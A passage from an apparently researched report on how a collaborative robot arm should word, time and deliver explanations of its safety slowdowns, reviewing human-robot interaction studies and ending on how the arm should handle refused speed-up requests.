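| Breakdown | How much each part of the reward contributes to an action | How much each limit reduces the arm's speed |

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that participants had a higher workload and poorer understanding when there were more features. Direct information worked well regardless of the number of features, but giving all or nearly all of the information was associated with higher workload. Abstractions supported understanding better than every approach except direct information. When there were many features, abstractions were also associated with lower workload and better ratings from participants.

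A general explanation therefore seems to take less effort than the full one, but not to produce better understanding. This supports giving the complete rule to an operator who has time to study it, and a simplified version to a co-worker who is busy. In her doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) draws a similar conclusion from experiments that also varied how many tasks people did at once. She adds that the abstraction has to suit the task, the setting and the user.

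A simplified reason can also draw attention away from whatever it leaves out. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), participants taught a robot by guiding its arm by hand. When the robot first explained which features of the task it was unsure about, their demonstrations corrected its reward function better. But the demonstrations also varied more on the features it hadn't mentioned, which suggests that participants paid less attention to those. A worker who hears only "A forklift is blocking my view" may likewise stop watching her own distance from the arm.

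People don't simply prefer short messages, though their preferences are a weaker guide than their performance. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 people compared explanations of a software agent's behaviour. They preferred explanations that gave ample information and covered the agent's overall strategy rather than its next action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) measured 124 non-experts' mental models of a game-playing agent. Only the group that saw both the agent's focus of attention and its predicted rewards did significantly better than the control group. This result fits the earlier advice to give both a purpose and a trigger.

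### Separate settings for detail, focus and length

Designers can give a robot a few settings and choose values for each situation, so it doesn't need to run an optimisation every time it speaks. A 2016 design by Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, for a robot that describes its journeys through a building, has settings for abstraction, specificity and locality (which part of the route the robot talks about).

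Sridharan and Meadows, in *Towards a Theory of Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, consider that design too closely tied to navigation, and propose three settings for robots in general:

- **Abstraction** is how finely the robot describes the world. It can talk about rooms and cups, or about small areas within a room and the handle of a cup.
- **Specificity** is what the robot focuses on. If it took a longer corridor, it can mention only that the shorter one was crowded, or add its energy level and its ability to move safely.
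- **Verbosity** is how much of the answer the robot gives. It can describe the last action in a plan, every action, or every action with its conditions and effects.

The robot chooses a value for each setting when someone asks a question, and revises it if her feedback shows that the answer didn't suit her. For the arm, lower abstraction would turn "You are close" into "Your left hand is 0.9 m from my gripper". Broader focus would add the load the arm is carrying, and higher verbosity would include the steps from detecting her to slowing down.

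None of these settings changes the arm's explanation from the trigger to the purpose, so designers need a separate setting for how much of the reason to include: none, the trigger, the rule or the purpose.

*Improving robot understanding using conversational AI* comes closer to this by varying detail and justification independently. In its trial, a robot arm sorted cubes and ran into two planned problems, a cube with the wrong code and a cube out of reach. The robot first reported "Error occurred". If the user asked what was wrong, it gave more detail, for example that it couldn't reach the item. If she asked why, it gave a justification, which was brief in one version of the dialogue and came with full detail in the other.

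Five of the ten participants resolved the error with the brief version and eight with the detailed one, but ten people are too few to rule out chance. Choosing the setting based on the question is still a useful idea, because someone who asks "what?" needs different information from someone who asks "why?" "Error occurred" would be a poor start for a safety message, though, because it suggests a fault even when the arm is working properly.

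### Changing the reason as people gain experience

A worker who has heard the same reason many times should need a less detailed explanation. Ibanez (2024), in *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested this with 40 university students. Each student supervised a simulated firefighting robot that made some decisions alone and passed morally sensitive ones to the student. One group received the same full explanation every time. The other group's messages became shorter after one, two, four and six decisions of the same kind, and their charts lost detail.

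| Measure | Full explanation throughout | Shrinking explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (0–7) | 5.38 | 5.53 | 0.68 |
| Trust in its morality (0–7) | 5.32 | 5.73 | 0.75 |
| Satisfaction with explanations (1–5) | 3.89 | 3.82 | 0.73 |
| Share of its allocations that students overrode | 6.0% | 2.9% | 0.25 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. A study of this size would reliably detect only a large effect, so the result doesn't show that the two approaches are equally good. The thesis also didn't measure understanding, workload or reading time, the outcomes that shorter messages would be most likely to affect.

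The later messages were mostly just shorter, although the thesis calls them more abstract. An opening explanation of several sentences shrank to fragments such as "Continue or switch to offense?" The students never received a more general reason, so the experiment doesn't test a robot that moves from citing rules to explaining their purposes.

As workers gain experience with the arm, its messages should change in content as well as length. The robot has to track that experience separately for each cause, as with surprising actions. Before shortening any messages, an installer should check that workers can predict the arm's behaviour, because counting messages shows only that the robot delivered them.

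### A rule for choosing the level

When someone asks a question, the robot should start with the fewest facts that rule out her foil (the alternative she had in mind), because a shorter answer would leave the question open. It can then adjust the answer to her role, her familiarity with this cause and the time she has. *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (2019) shows how much the explanation of the same event can vary by role. When a robot fails to grasp something, it tells a bystander "I could not reach the object", but it tells an expert operator that it found no valid inverse kinematics solution, meaning no set of joint angles that would put its hand in the right place.

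| Person | A few seconds, hands busy | Time to stop and listen |
|---|---|---|
| Co-worker new to this cause | Trigger and purpose | Trigger, rule and purpose |
| Co-worker familiar with this cause | Next-action message | Trigger and rule, with an occasional reminder of the purpose |
| Operator | Trigger and the name of the active constraint | Trigger, exact rule, purpose and any other active constraints |
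| Bystander | Next-action message | Trigger, plus the purpose if they ask |

When time is short, the robot gives the new co-worker the purpose before the rule, because she will know from "in case you step towards me" to be careful about moving closer, while "1.19 m" means little until she has learned to judge that distance. The robot should give the rule at the next pause so that she knows where to stand.

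Whether a person counts as "new" to a cause depends on their experience of that particular cause under the current settings. If a technician fits a heavier gripper and the clearance rises from 1.19 m to 1.40 m, the robot should give the reason again, even to someone who has worked beside it for years.

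## Wording a general reason so that a non-expert understands it

A robot can pick the right facts and still confuse people by phrasing them badly. "Separation below protective limit" and "You are too close for me to run at full speed" describe the same active constraint, but only the second is likely to mean much to a worker who hasn't read the arm's handbook. Designers can write most of these sentences before the robot starts work, leaving gaps for it to fill from the decision trace.

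### Name the harm

If a robot arm says "I slow down for safety reasons", the worker has to guess what might go wrong. She might think the arm is protecting the part it holds and see no particular reason to keep her hands clear. If it says "I slow down so that I can stop before I touch you", she knows who is at risk and from what. Warning labels on household products often work the same way. People learn much more from "Causes severe burns", which gives them a reason to wear gloves, than from "Caution" alone.

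The robot's message should name the harm identified in the risk assessment, at the severity given there. Alarming wording may be justified on a warning label, which usually has one chance to make someone careful. But a robot arm slows many times a shift when nothing has gone wrong, and "I could crush your hand" would make every ordinary slowdown sound like a near miss. It would also be false if the risk assessment found that the arm could only bruise the worker's hand.

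People also seem to like explanations that give a purpose. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues, 2025), 54 people watched short animations of traffic seen from above and explained in writing what one of the cars did. Another 382 people rated how satisfying, complete and detailed the explanations were. Explanations that gave a purpose scored higher than explanations of how things could have gone differently. The best predictor of a high rating was how strongly the raters thought an explanation was about the car's goals or intentions.

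In one scene, the car turns right and stops for pedestrians at a crossing. An explanation that the car was obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe scored 4.8 out of 5, whereas "It just followed the directions" scored 2.06. Both writers had been asked to explain the car's purpose, but only the first mentioned the pedestrians. The first explanation was also longer, so mentioning them may not be the reason it scored higher.

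The raters never had to predict what the car would do next, so the study shows which explanations people like, not which ones they understand. It also doesn't support giving a purpose alone. Gyevnar and colleagues found that 73% of the explanations combined at least two kinds of reason, such as the crossing the car had detected and its aim of letting people cross. This fits the earlier household survey, in which a robot's goal by itself scored close to the bottom.

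### Tie the reason to what is happening now

A general reason is easier to grasp when the worker can see an example of it. *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving on Driving Performance, Cognitive Load* (2024) gives a good example from an experiment in which a self-driving car taught people to drive on a racetrack. The car said that it was moving "to the left edge of the track" and added that this reduced the traction it needed to get round the curve. The learner could see the move and use the principle at the next bend. A robot arm can do the same by saying, "You are close, so I have slowed down. That way I can stop before I touch you if you step towards me."

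The best-known experiment on the first half of such a message is reported in *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014). In it, 64 students drove a 12 km course in a simulator, where the car braked by itself for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. Depending on their group, the drivers heard "Car is braking", "Obstacle ahead", both, or nothing. The paper calls the first a "how" message and the second a "why" message. This report calls them a next-action message and a trigger. No group heard a message that gave the purpose of braking.

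Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard about the obstacle. Among drivers who did not hear "Car is braking", hearing about the obstacle made no difference to how often they ran over the edge. Drivers who heard about the obstacle, with or without "Car is braking", rated the car higher on qualities such as helpfulness and reliability than those who did not (24.3 compared with 21.4, on an index that apparently runs from 4 to 40).

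The driving result is statistically weak. The researchers tested six measures of driving, including collisions and speeding, and only this one differed between groups. Correcting for six tests would raise its p-value from about 0.011 to about 0.065, which is no longer significant. The researchers also report that drivers felt worst when they heard both parts, but this conflicts with the printed averages if, as they say, higher scores mean better feelings. It is therefore unclear whether the fuller message bothered people.

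Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering. A worker who hears only "I am slowing down" could similarly rely on the arm to keep her safe. This is a reason to add the trigger even to short messages, though a weak one, because the worker isn't steering anything.

Later work on cars has looked more at timing. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) describes an experiment in which drivers got the explanation only after the car had asked them to take over. They felt they understood the car better, but their trust in it did not rise significantly. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, quoted in DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*, says that explanations build trust only if they come before the car acts. Koo and colleagues played their messages before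 the car acted, so a robot arm that gives its reason after slowing may not get the same ratings. Late explanations still seem to improve understanding, so timing matters less if that is the aim.

### Leave out only the details that made no difference

In a 2024 experiment, Omeiza and colleagues tested what happens when a message describes the trigger vaguely. Thirty-nine people wore a virtual-reality headset and took three simulated car rides of about four to five minutes each. On one ride, the car called every traffic light a "traffic sign", every pedestrian a "road user" and everything from a bicycle to a van a "vehicle". On the other two, it used specific words, which exposed harmless mistakes in what it had recognised. The researchers set the error rate at 5% on one and 50% on the other.

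| Average per passenger | Vague wording | Specific wording, 5% errors | Specific wording, 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Feeling of wanting to take over (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses to report feeling confused, anxious or unsafe | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Perceived safety on the ride with vague explanations did not differ significantly from either of the other two rides, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that vague explanations made passengers feel less safe. It was almost identical to perceived safety on the ride with few errors. The difference from the error-filled ride narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of about 0.065 when recalculated from the published average ranks. The same method reproduces the p-values that Omeiza and colleagues report for anxiety, which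 was significantly higher on the error-filled ride than on either of the others.

*Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same experiment without the error-filled ride. Both papers have the same number of participants, the same ages and sexes, and the same averages for the two remaining rides. The earlier paper also gives average ranks of 2.15 and 2.22, which are impossible if each person ranked only two rides. The two papers should therefore be counted as one piece of evidence from 39 people, and that evidence is about vague triggers, not general purposes.

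The passengers' comments are more useful than the averages for deciding on wording. After the vague ride, six people found the explanations unintelligible and five called them vague. Nobody made either complaint about the specific rides. One passenger would have been more comfortable hearing whether the light was red or green. Another liked the general words because they were correct, and felt that the car understood its surroundings better.

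Both passengers can be right, because only one of the details they mention affected the driving. The car stopped because of the colour of the light, so a message that omits it explains very little. Whether the thing ahead was a van or a car made no difference, and naming it only added a possible mistake. The same test applies to the arm. If its software often mistakes trolleys for forklifts, "Something is blocking my view on the left" is better than "A forklift is blocking my view", because it is more likely to be true and tells the worker where to look. "Something near me has changed" is too vague, because it doesn't mention the blocked view that made the arm slow down.

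### Use words and measurements the worker already knows

Even familiar words can mislead when they don't say which way the robot's behaviour should change. In the experiment in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, 12 people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug across a table by moving it with their hands. The researchers told them beforehand that the robot should keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from people and electronics. Each person taught it in three ways:

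- The robot asked for demonstrations without giving any guidance.
- The robot first showed the path it would take.
- The robot named what it was unsure about, such as its distance to the laptop, and asked the person to focus on that.

The robot's learned behaviour improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 after it named the problem. It got worse by 0.016 after people watched it move, and by 0.018 when they had no guidance. People who watched the robot often misidentified what it was getting wrong.

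However, the gain depended on how the software used the demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, the software gave that feature extra weight in the new demonstrations, on the assumption that people had attended to it. Without the extra weight, the same demonstrations made the robot worse by 0.017. When the software applied the extra weight in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanation may therefore have helped mostly by indicating which feature people had in mind, which the software could then use. The explanation had no detectable effect on workload. Five people preferred it, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance.

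The phrase "distance to the laptop" was also ambiguous. According to *Robots That Know What to Ask*, some participants took it as a request to show a safe working distance and brought the mug closer, while others kept it as far away as possible. Participants' average distances from the laptop varied about twice as much as without guidance. When the robot asked about its distance to a person, they varied more than four times as much. This happened even though all participants knew that the robot was supposed to stay away from both.

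A worker beside a robot arm could misread the explanation "I am adjusting for your distance." The robot could instead say "You are too close for full speed," which takes about as long to say and tells her which way to move.

Measurements also need translating into everyday terms, such as steps. Everyone knows roughly how long a step is, and even a short step back of 0.5 m would take the worker from 0.9 m to 1.4 m away. At that distance the arm can run at full speed, even when it picks up the heavier part. Designers who replace a number with an everyday measure should always round towards more clearance, although the worker may then give up some space she could have used.

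Technical terms are the more obvious problem, as the confused workers in the manufacturing evaluation showed. Unusual wording is less of a problem if it stays consistent. One of Omeiza's passengers found the terminology in the vague ride strange at first, but gained some confidence because the car used it so consistently. A designer should choose one phrase for each active constraint and keep it. If the arm says "my view is blocked" on Monday and "I can't see well" on Tuesday, the worker may wonder whether these are two different problems.

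### Answer what the worker expected instead

The worker 0.9 m away expected the arm to carry on, so the message should explain why that would have been unsafe: "At full speed, I might not be able to stop in time if you stepped towards me."

She may also have her own theory about the cause, for instance that the arm is breaking down. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, studied which explanations help people without robotics training to find the real cause of a failure. They recruited 80 people online and excluded 10 who made no mistakes in the first round, since they were probably not novices. The other 70 watched a simulated robot fail to move things such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter. After six failures without any explanation, they saw twelve more, and for each one chose the cause and a way to fix it. One group still got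 no explanation, and the other four got different kinds. For an object that the robot couldn't see, these were:

| What the explanation contained | Example |
|---|---|
| The failed action | "Robot could not find the object." |
| The failed action and its cause | "Robot could not find the object because the object is hidden from view." |
| The last completed action and the failed one | The robot finished scanning the objects in front of it but could not find the one it wanted. |
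| The last completed action, the failed one and the cause | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object because it is hidden from view. |

People who were told the cause of a failure improved more at identifying what had gone wrong than people who were told only about actions. They also improved more at finding a fix than people who got no explanation. Explanations that mentioned the last completed action helped more than no explanation on both tasks. Das and colleagues conclude that a good explanation needs both the cause and the recent history. The evidence for including the cause is clearer, because none of their reported comparisons shows that adding history improves an explanation that already gives the cause.

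Mentioning what has worked may still help, because it rules out other causes. If the robot arm has finished scanning, its camera presumably isn't broken. The arm could say "I am working normally, but something is blocking my view on the left", and the worker would know not to call maintenance. It should say this only if its self-checks support the claim.

In a second experiment, with 41 people, a neural network wrote the explanations. They helped people identify causes about as well as hand-written ones did, but each group had only 12 to 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers trained ten versions of the network, and on average about 18% of a version's explanations were wrong, including some that gave the wrong cause. For safety messages, fixed sentences that the robot fills in from its decision trace seem better. They serve the same purpose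 and can't give the wrong cause unless the trace itself is wrong.

A robot can also tell the worker what would bring about the alternative, as in "Take one step back and I can speed up again." The evidence on such statements is mixed. Gyevnar and colleagues describe an experiment by Celar and Byrne with software that judged whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving. Participants were more satisfied when told that three units would have kept the person under the limit than when told that five units had put the person over it. Such explanations also help people predict what a system will do. But in the driving study by Gyevnar and colleagues, people rated explanations of how things could have gone differently below those that gave a purpose.

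The disagreement may come from differences between the systems that people were judging. The alcohol limit is a single threshold, so describing one alternative explains nearly the whole rule, while a car in traffic could have acted differently for dozens of reasons. The explanations of what could have changed were also longer and had more complicated sentences. Purpose explanations were requested by asking why the car did what it did "over different actions", so some of them probably described an alternative too. An arm that slows at a set distance is much more like the alcohol limit, so the sentence about stepping back is worth including when there is time for it.

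### Say where the reason stops applying

The main danger in wording a general reason is overstating what the robot does. "I always stop before I touch you" is short, friendly and easy to remember, but it is false in several situations that a worker may meet in the same week.

| Situation | Why the promise fails | More accurate wording |
|---|---|---|
| She guides the arm by hand | She is already touching it, and it keeps moving | "You are guiding me, so I will keep moving while you hold me." |
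| The task allows light contact | The arm limits how hard it presses and may still touch her | "I may touch you lightly. I limit how hard I press to avoid hurting you." |
| Something blocks a sensor | The arm can't count on stopping for someone it can't detect | "Something is blocking my view on the left. I have slowed down, but I can't see you there." |
| Someone runs at the arm | They may reach it before it has stopped | "I can stop in time if you walk towards me, but not if you run." |

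The problems in the first two rows are hard to spot because nothing has malfunctioned. The arm has switched to another safety function, with its own rule and purpose, but the worker may still be relying on the sentence she learned under the old one. The arm should therefore announce the new reason whenever it changes mode. Designers can catch such problems early by checking whether each general sentence is true in every mode the arm can enter. If a sentence is false in one mode, they can add a condition or have the arm use it only in the modes where it is true.

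"Always", "never" and "safe" are risky words in a robot's explanation because they can cover situations the designer may not have considered. "So that I can stop" is a weaker promise than "I will stop", but a busy listener may not notice the difference. A condition the listener can picture, such as "if you step towards me", probably limits the promise more effectively than a carefully chosen verb.

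A worker can read more into a robot's stated purpose than is there, even when the statement is accurate. If she is told that the arm stops before it touches her, she may think that the two of them cannot collide, but she will bump into the arm if she keeps walking toward it after it stops.

The arm can usually detect a blocked sensor and report it at the time, but if its sensors miss a hand under the bench, it can't warn anyone. So someone has to tell the worker about permanent blind spots before she starts, and the arm can repeat the warning occasionally.

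A robot can't list every exception in a spoken message, so it should include the one that the worker could run into during her current task and that would hurt her if she trusted the general reason. For example, the robot could say "I can't see under the bench" so that she knows where to be careful. "My sensors may not detect everything" wouldn't help her, because it is true of every robot and she can't act on it.

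Admitting a robot's limits may make people uneasy, as the error-filled ride in Omeiza's study did. The errors on that ride were harmless, so passengers became more anxious without learning anything they could use to protect themselves. A blind spot under the bench can lead to an injury, so it is worth mentioning even if it makes the worker less comfortable.

### One message in four drafts

Suppose the arm has dropped to 0.25 m/s because the worker is 0.9 m away, and its sensors can't see under the bench. The first draft comes more or less straight from the controller:

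> "SSM active. Separation 0.90 m, PSD 1.19 m. Speed limited to 250 mm/s."

SSM stands for speed and separation monitoring, and PSD for protective separation distance. The message is accurate, and an operator looking for a wrong setting might want this detail. But a co-worker would learn only that something is "active" and "limited", which could easily sound like a fault.

> "I have slowed down because you are 0.9 m away."

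The second draft uses ordinary words and includes the trigger. The worker now knows that the arm has responded to her, but not what danger this is meant to prevent, and she has to judge 0.9 m by eye.

> "I always slow down near people so that I never touch them."

This third draft adds a purpose and is the easiest of the four to remember. But it no longer mentions the worker or this slowdown, and it includes two guarantees that the arm can't meet. If she believes the draft, she has no reason to keep her hands out from under the bench.

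> "You are about one step away, so I have slowed down. At this speed, I can stop before I touch you if you step towards me. I can't see under the bench, so keep your hands out of there."

The fourth draft includes the trigger, the purpose and the limit that matters for this job. It refers to a step instead of a measurement, and "at this speed" suggests why the arm could not run at full speed. The sentence about stopping is true because the arm needs only about 0.66 m at 0.25 m/s.

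At 150 words a minute, the message takes about 16 seconds to say, which is too long for someone with her hands full. The first two sentences take about 10 seconds and still give her the trigger and the purpose. If the arm says only those, she needs to get the warning about the bench some other way before she starts work, because only that warning protects her where the arm can't.

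## Delivering the reason and answering what comes back

Even the two-sentence version of the arm's message takes about 10 seconds to say, and the arm can stop in 0.4 seconds. So if a worker is given the reason only during the event, she will hear most of it after the event is over. Designers can avoid this by splitting the message to fit the time she has. She learns the purpose before she starts work, gets a short cue during the event, and hears the fuller reason when she asks for it.

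### Why the purpose has to come first

Suppose she turns round, steps towards the arm and has half a second to react. At 150 words a minute, a voice can say about one word in that time. "So that I can stop before I touch you if you step towards me" has 14 words and takes more than five seconds to say. A screen wouldn't help, because she would have to look away from the arm to read it. To understand the sentence, she would also have to imagine something that hasn't happened, which is hard to do while pulling a hand back.

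For the same reason, her safety can't depend on the message. The controller has to slow the arm whether or not she hears it. The cue only tells her which of the reasons she already knows applies now, so it is useful mainly to people who have learned those reasons in training.

| When | Message | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Before her first shift | "I slow down so that I can stop before I touch you if you step towards me. I can't see under the bench, so keep your hands out of there." | A trainer, with the arm running |
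| As the arm slows | "Slowing: you're close." | A light near her work and a short sound, plus speech if she can hear it |
| When she asks why | "You are 0.9 m away, and at full speed I need 1.19 m. Take one step back and I can speed up again." | Speech, or a screen at the bench |

The training should include a demonstration. The worker can walk towards the arm from a few metres away, watch it slow, then step back and watch it speed up. Next, the trainer can park a trolley in front of a sensor with nobody nearby, so that the worker sees the arm slow for a different reason and hears a different cue ("Slowing: view blocked").

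### Explaining before or after the problem shows

Some problems give the robot enough warning to explain them in advance. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, tested whether people prefer this. They showed 186 people online three videos each of a mobile robot that had to pick up a screw and put it in a tray of gearbox parts. Something went wrong in every video, and the robot gave one of three messages:

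- The basic message was "I could not complete my task."
- The reactive message came after the failure and named the action that had failed, for example that the robot could not pick up the screw because it was not able to detect one.
- The proactive message came earlier. The robot kept checking the assumptions behind its plan, such as that the tray was within reach. When one of them failed, it named the problem and the step that it would now be unable to do.

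After each video, people chose the cause of the failure from a list. The table shows how many chose correctly.

| What went wrong | Basic | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The tray was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

People also trusted the proactive robot most (4.47 out of 7, compared with 4.08 for the reactive one and 3.66 for the basic one), and 127 of the 186 preferred its explanations.

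The proactive message came earlier than the reactive one, but it also named the cause, while the reactive one named only the failed action. These results therefore don't show that speaking early helped. Even the ratings of timing seem to depend partly on content. The basic and reactive messages came at the same point, yet people agreed more that the reactive one came at an appropriate time (4.35 out of 7, compared with 3.76 for the basic one). A robot that named the cause only after it had failed might do nearly as well as the proactive one, but LeMasurier and colleagues did not test that.

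Explaining early is still worthwhile when it lets the worker prevent the interruption. Someone walking toward the arm at 1.6 m/s gets from 3 m to 1.19 m in just over a second, which is barely enough time for the cue. But the arm's task plan already shows that the next part is heavier and that the arm will soon need 1.40 m of clearance. If the arm says "The next part is heavier, so I'll need more room" a few seconds before picking the part up, a worker standing at 1.25 m can step back and the arm won't have to slow down.

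Several participants thought a delay was reasonable if the robot was trying to solve the problem itself. This suggests that the arm can wait a moment before speaking, though it must still slow immediately. If someone walks past a sensor and blocks it for a second, the sensor may be clear again before the arm finishes its sentence.

### Speech, gestures and displays

Movement alone is a poor way to give a reason. *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (Han and Yanco, 2020) analyses answers from an online experiment in which 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup. The cup was slightly out of the robot's reach, but the researchers did not tell the participants this. Depending on the version, the robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at the cup and repeatedly moved its arm towards it. In half of the versions, it also shook its head.

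People wanted an explanation in every version. They took the headshake for disobedience and could not tell what the arm movements were for. When asked why they wanted one, 98 people mentioned that the robot had not done what they expected, 43 wanted to fix the robot or get help for it, and 21 wanted to correct something they had done themselves. A worker who wants to fix the robot, get help for it or correct their own actions needs to know what caused the problem. An industrial arm that hesitates or backs away without explanation could easily seem disobedient or broken too.

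In an in-person study by Ngo (2024), a robot that moved blocks explained its failures with head movements, either alone or combined with arm movements, a projected image or speech. People preferred speech to the non-verbal explanations. Stange and Kopp point out in *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation* that speech also lets people ask for an explanation as part of the same conversation.

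Speech loses much of this advantage in a loud workshop where people wear hearing protection. The light then has to be where the worker will see it while looking at her hands. The fuller reason can appear on a screen when she presses a button marked "Why?". This would also suit the participants in Pro²Future's cobot study, who asked for short text and light signals.

Displays can show more than a lamp does. Smithsonian Magazine's *A New Study Finds People Prefer Robots That Explain Themselves* describes a robot that learned to open medicine bottles, from a study by Edmonds and colleagues. The robot had a symbolic model of the steps and a touch-based model that used the forces on its gripper, and it opened bottles best when it used both. The researchers also turned both models into explanations that showed, over time, which step the robot was on and the forces on its gripper. For a safety decision,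 the equivalent displays would show the next action and some of the evidence behind it, but not the action's purpose.

Displays of intended motion have a similar limit. A projector or an augmented-reality headset can draw the arm's planned path over the bench, but the path doesn't show the worker why the arm has slowed down. According to earlier work cited in *Towards A Robot Explanation System*, a robot's non-verbal behaviour can help people anticipate its actions, but knowing the reason can improve their predictions, especially when the behaviour is hard to interpret.

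A display can convey a trigger or a rule, though. Highlighting the trolley that blocks a sensor shows the trigger. A line projected on the floor 1.19 m from the arm shows the rule, and a worker can follow it without judging distances. If the line moves in to about 0.66 m when the arm slows, she can also see that a slower arm needs less room, which brings her close to working out the purpose. The line should allow for the arm's next few movements as well as its present position. Designers could also shade the areas that the sensors can't see.

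The robot can use what the worker does after the cue to help choose its next words. Bielefeld University's *Robot Nao as an Attentive Explainer* (2025) describes a model that lets Nao, a small humanoid robot, choose how to phrase its help based on the person's earlier behaviour and likely state of mind. It can mention what not to do, as in "Don't swirl, but shake" for mixing liquids in a bottle. The researchers say this can help draw attention away from the wrong object or activity. If the worker hears "Slowing: you're close" and moves sideways round the arm, "Not sideways, back" would correct her in about a second. If she interrupts with a question, the arm should answer her before finishing what it was saying.

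### Refusing an unsafe instruction

Once the worker knows why the arm is slow, she may disagree and tell it to speed up. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions that an instruction should meet before a robot accepts it. Each unmet condition gives the robot a different reason to refuse, and what the person has to do next depends on which one it is. The examples below apply the conditions to the arm.

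| Condition | Refusal if the condition fails | What the worker can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge:** the robot knows how to do it | "I don't have a program for that part." | Ask the operator to load one |
| **Capacity:** it is physically able to do it | "That part is too heavy for me." | Use the hoist |
| **Priority and timing:** it can do it now | "I have to finish this part first." | Wait |
| **Role and obligation:** it has to obey this person on this matter | "Only the operator can change that setting." | Ask the operator |
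| **Permissibility:** doing it violates no principle | "I can't speed up while you are this close. I might not stop in time." | Step back |

A robot could answer every case in the table with "Sorry, I can't do that," but the answer wouldn't help with any of them. In the software Briggs and Scheutz describe, the robot says this only when it has found no specific reason for the failure.

For the last two conditions, the robot applies a logical rule, adopting a goal if its role obliges it to and nothing permits it to decline. A supervisor's wish normally creates an obligation, but some goals are reserved for an administrator. The robot may decline anything that could harm a person or itself.

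That rule is too weak for an arm that works near people. Permission to decline stops this particular rule from producing the goal, but the robot could still adopt the goal for some other reason. In a workplace, possible harm to a person has to rule the action out. The safety controller should also enforce its limits regardless of the dialogue software's output, so that nothing a person says can make the arm move faster than those limits allow.

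Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated their software on a Nao robot standing on a desk. When someone told it to walk towards the edge, it replied, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." The person repeated the instruction, and the robot said, "But, it is unsafe." The person then promised to catch it, and it agreed to walk forward.

The first refusal is a good model because it names the trigger. The second is vaguer, although someone who repeats an instruction probably needs a fuller reason. The robot at the bench should add to its explanation each time the person repeats the instruction, giving the trigger first, then the rule, and then the rule's purpose, but its decision must stay the same. The robot that gave these refusals also accepted a promise to catch it, which is a separate problem because it had no way to check the promise. This was tolerable only because a fall would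 have damaged the robot rather than hurt a person.

People respond to a robot's refusals, at least in the laboratory. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which participants told a robot to knock down towers of drink cans. The robot protested when they chose the red tower, which it had just finished building. If other towers were still standing, nearly everyone responded by sending the robot to one of those instead. Between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot stopped refusing. But the robot gave in after three repeated requests, and if the arm did the same, workers would soon learn to repeat a request until it complied.

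### How strongly to word the refusal

Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, studied how forcefully a robot should refuse. They drew on politeness theory, which holds that people want to protect their public image. A refusal on moral grounds threatens that image by expressing disapproval, so the researchers expected people to want stronger wording for worse requests.

In one study, 58 people watched videos of a humanoid robot teaching two students the board game Battleship. While one student was out of the room, the other asked the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot answered with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!").

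People found the rebuke much too harsh a response to a student's request for a hint. The data were about 89,000 times more likely if people found it too harsh than if they found it about right. They found the mild question not harsh enough for the wallet, but the evidence for this was weak, with a ratio of 2.7. The only clear drop in the robot's likeability came when it rebuked the student for wanting a hint. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a robot should err towards the milder wording.

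These were moral requests, and the participants were onlookers watching a video. A worker who tells the arm to speed up while she stands 0.9 m away usually hasn't done anything wrong. She is the one at risk and may not know it, so "You shouldn't ask me that" would be insulting. In a follow-up with 118 people, which Briggs and colleagues summarise, ratings also depended on the apparent gender of the robot and of the person it refused, so designers who give an arm a voice shouldn't expect the same wording to come across the same way everywhere.

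A mild question has a different drawback in a safety message, because the worker might take "Are you sure you want me to speed up?" as an offer. Briggs and colleagues cite evidence that even asking for clarification about an inappropriate request, instead of rejecting it, can badly influence the person who made it and bystanders. They also expect refusals to work best if they are brief when time is short and direct when someone could get hurt. They have yet to test this, but it seems right for the arm.

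A robot can refuse firmly and still be gentle with the worker. For example, "I can't speed up while you're this close. One step back is enough" makes the refusal clear without blaming the worker for asking. Jackson and colleagues did not test a plain statement like this, so an installer should try it with a few workers.

### When the worker knows something the arm doesn't

Suppose the worker has parked a trolley in front of the arm's left sensor. She is 1.5 m away, far enough for full speed, but the arm stays at 0.25 m/s because the sensor's view is blocked. She has just walked round the trolley and knows that nobody is behind it. "There's no one there," she says. "Go back to full speed."

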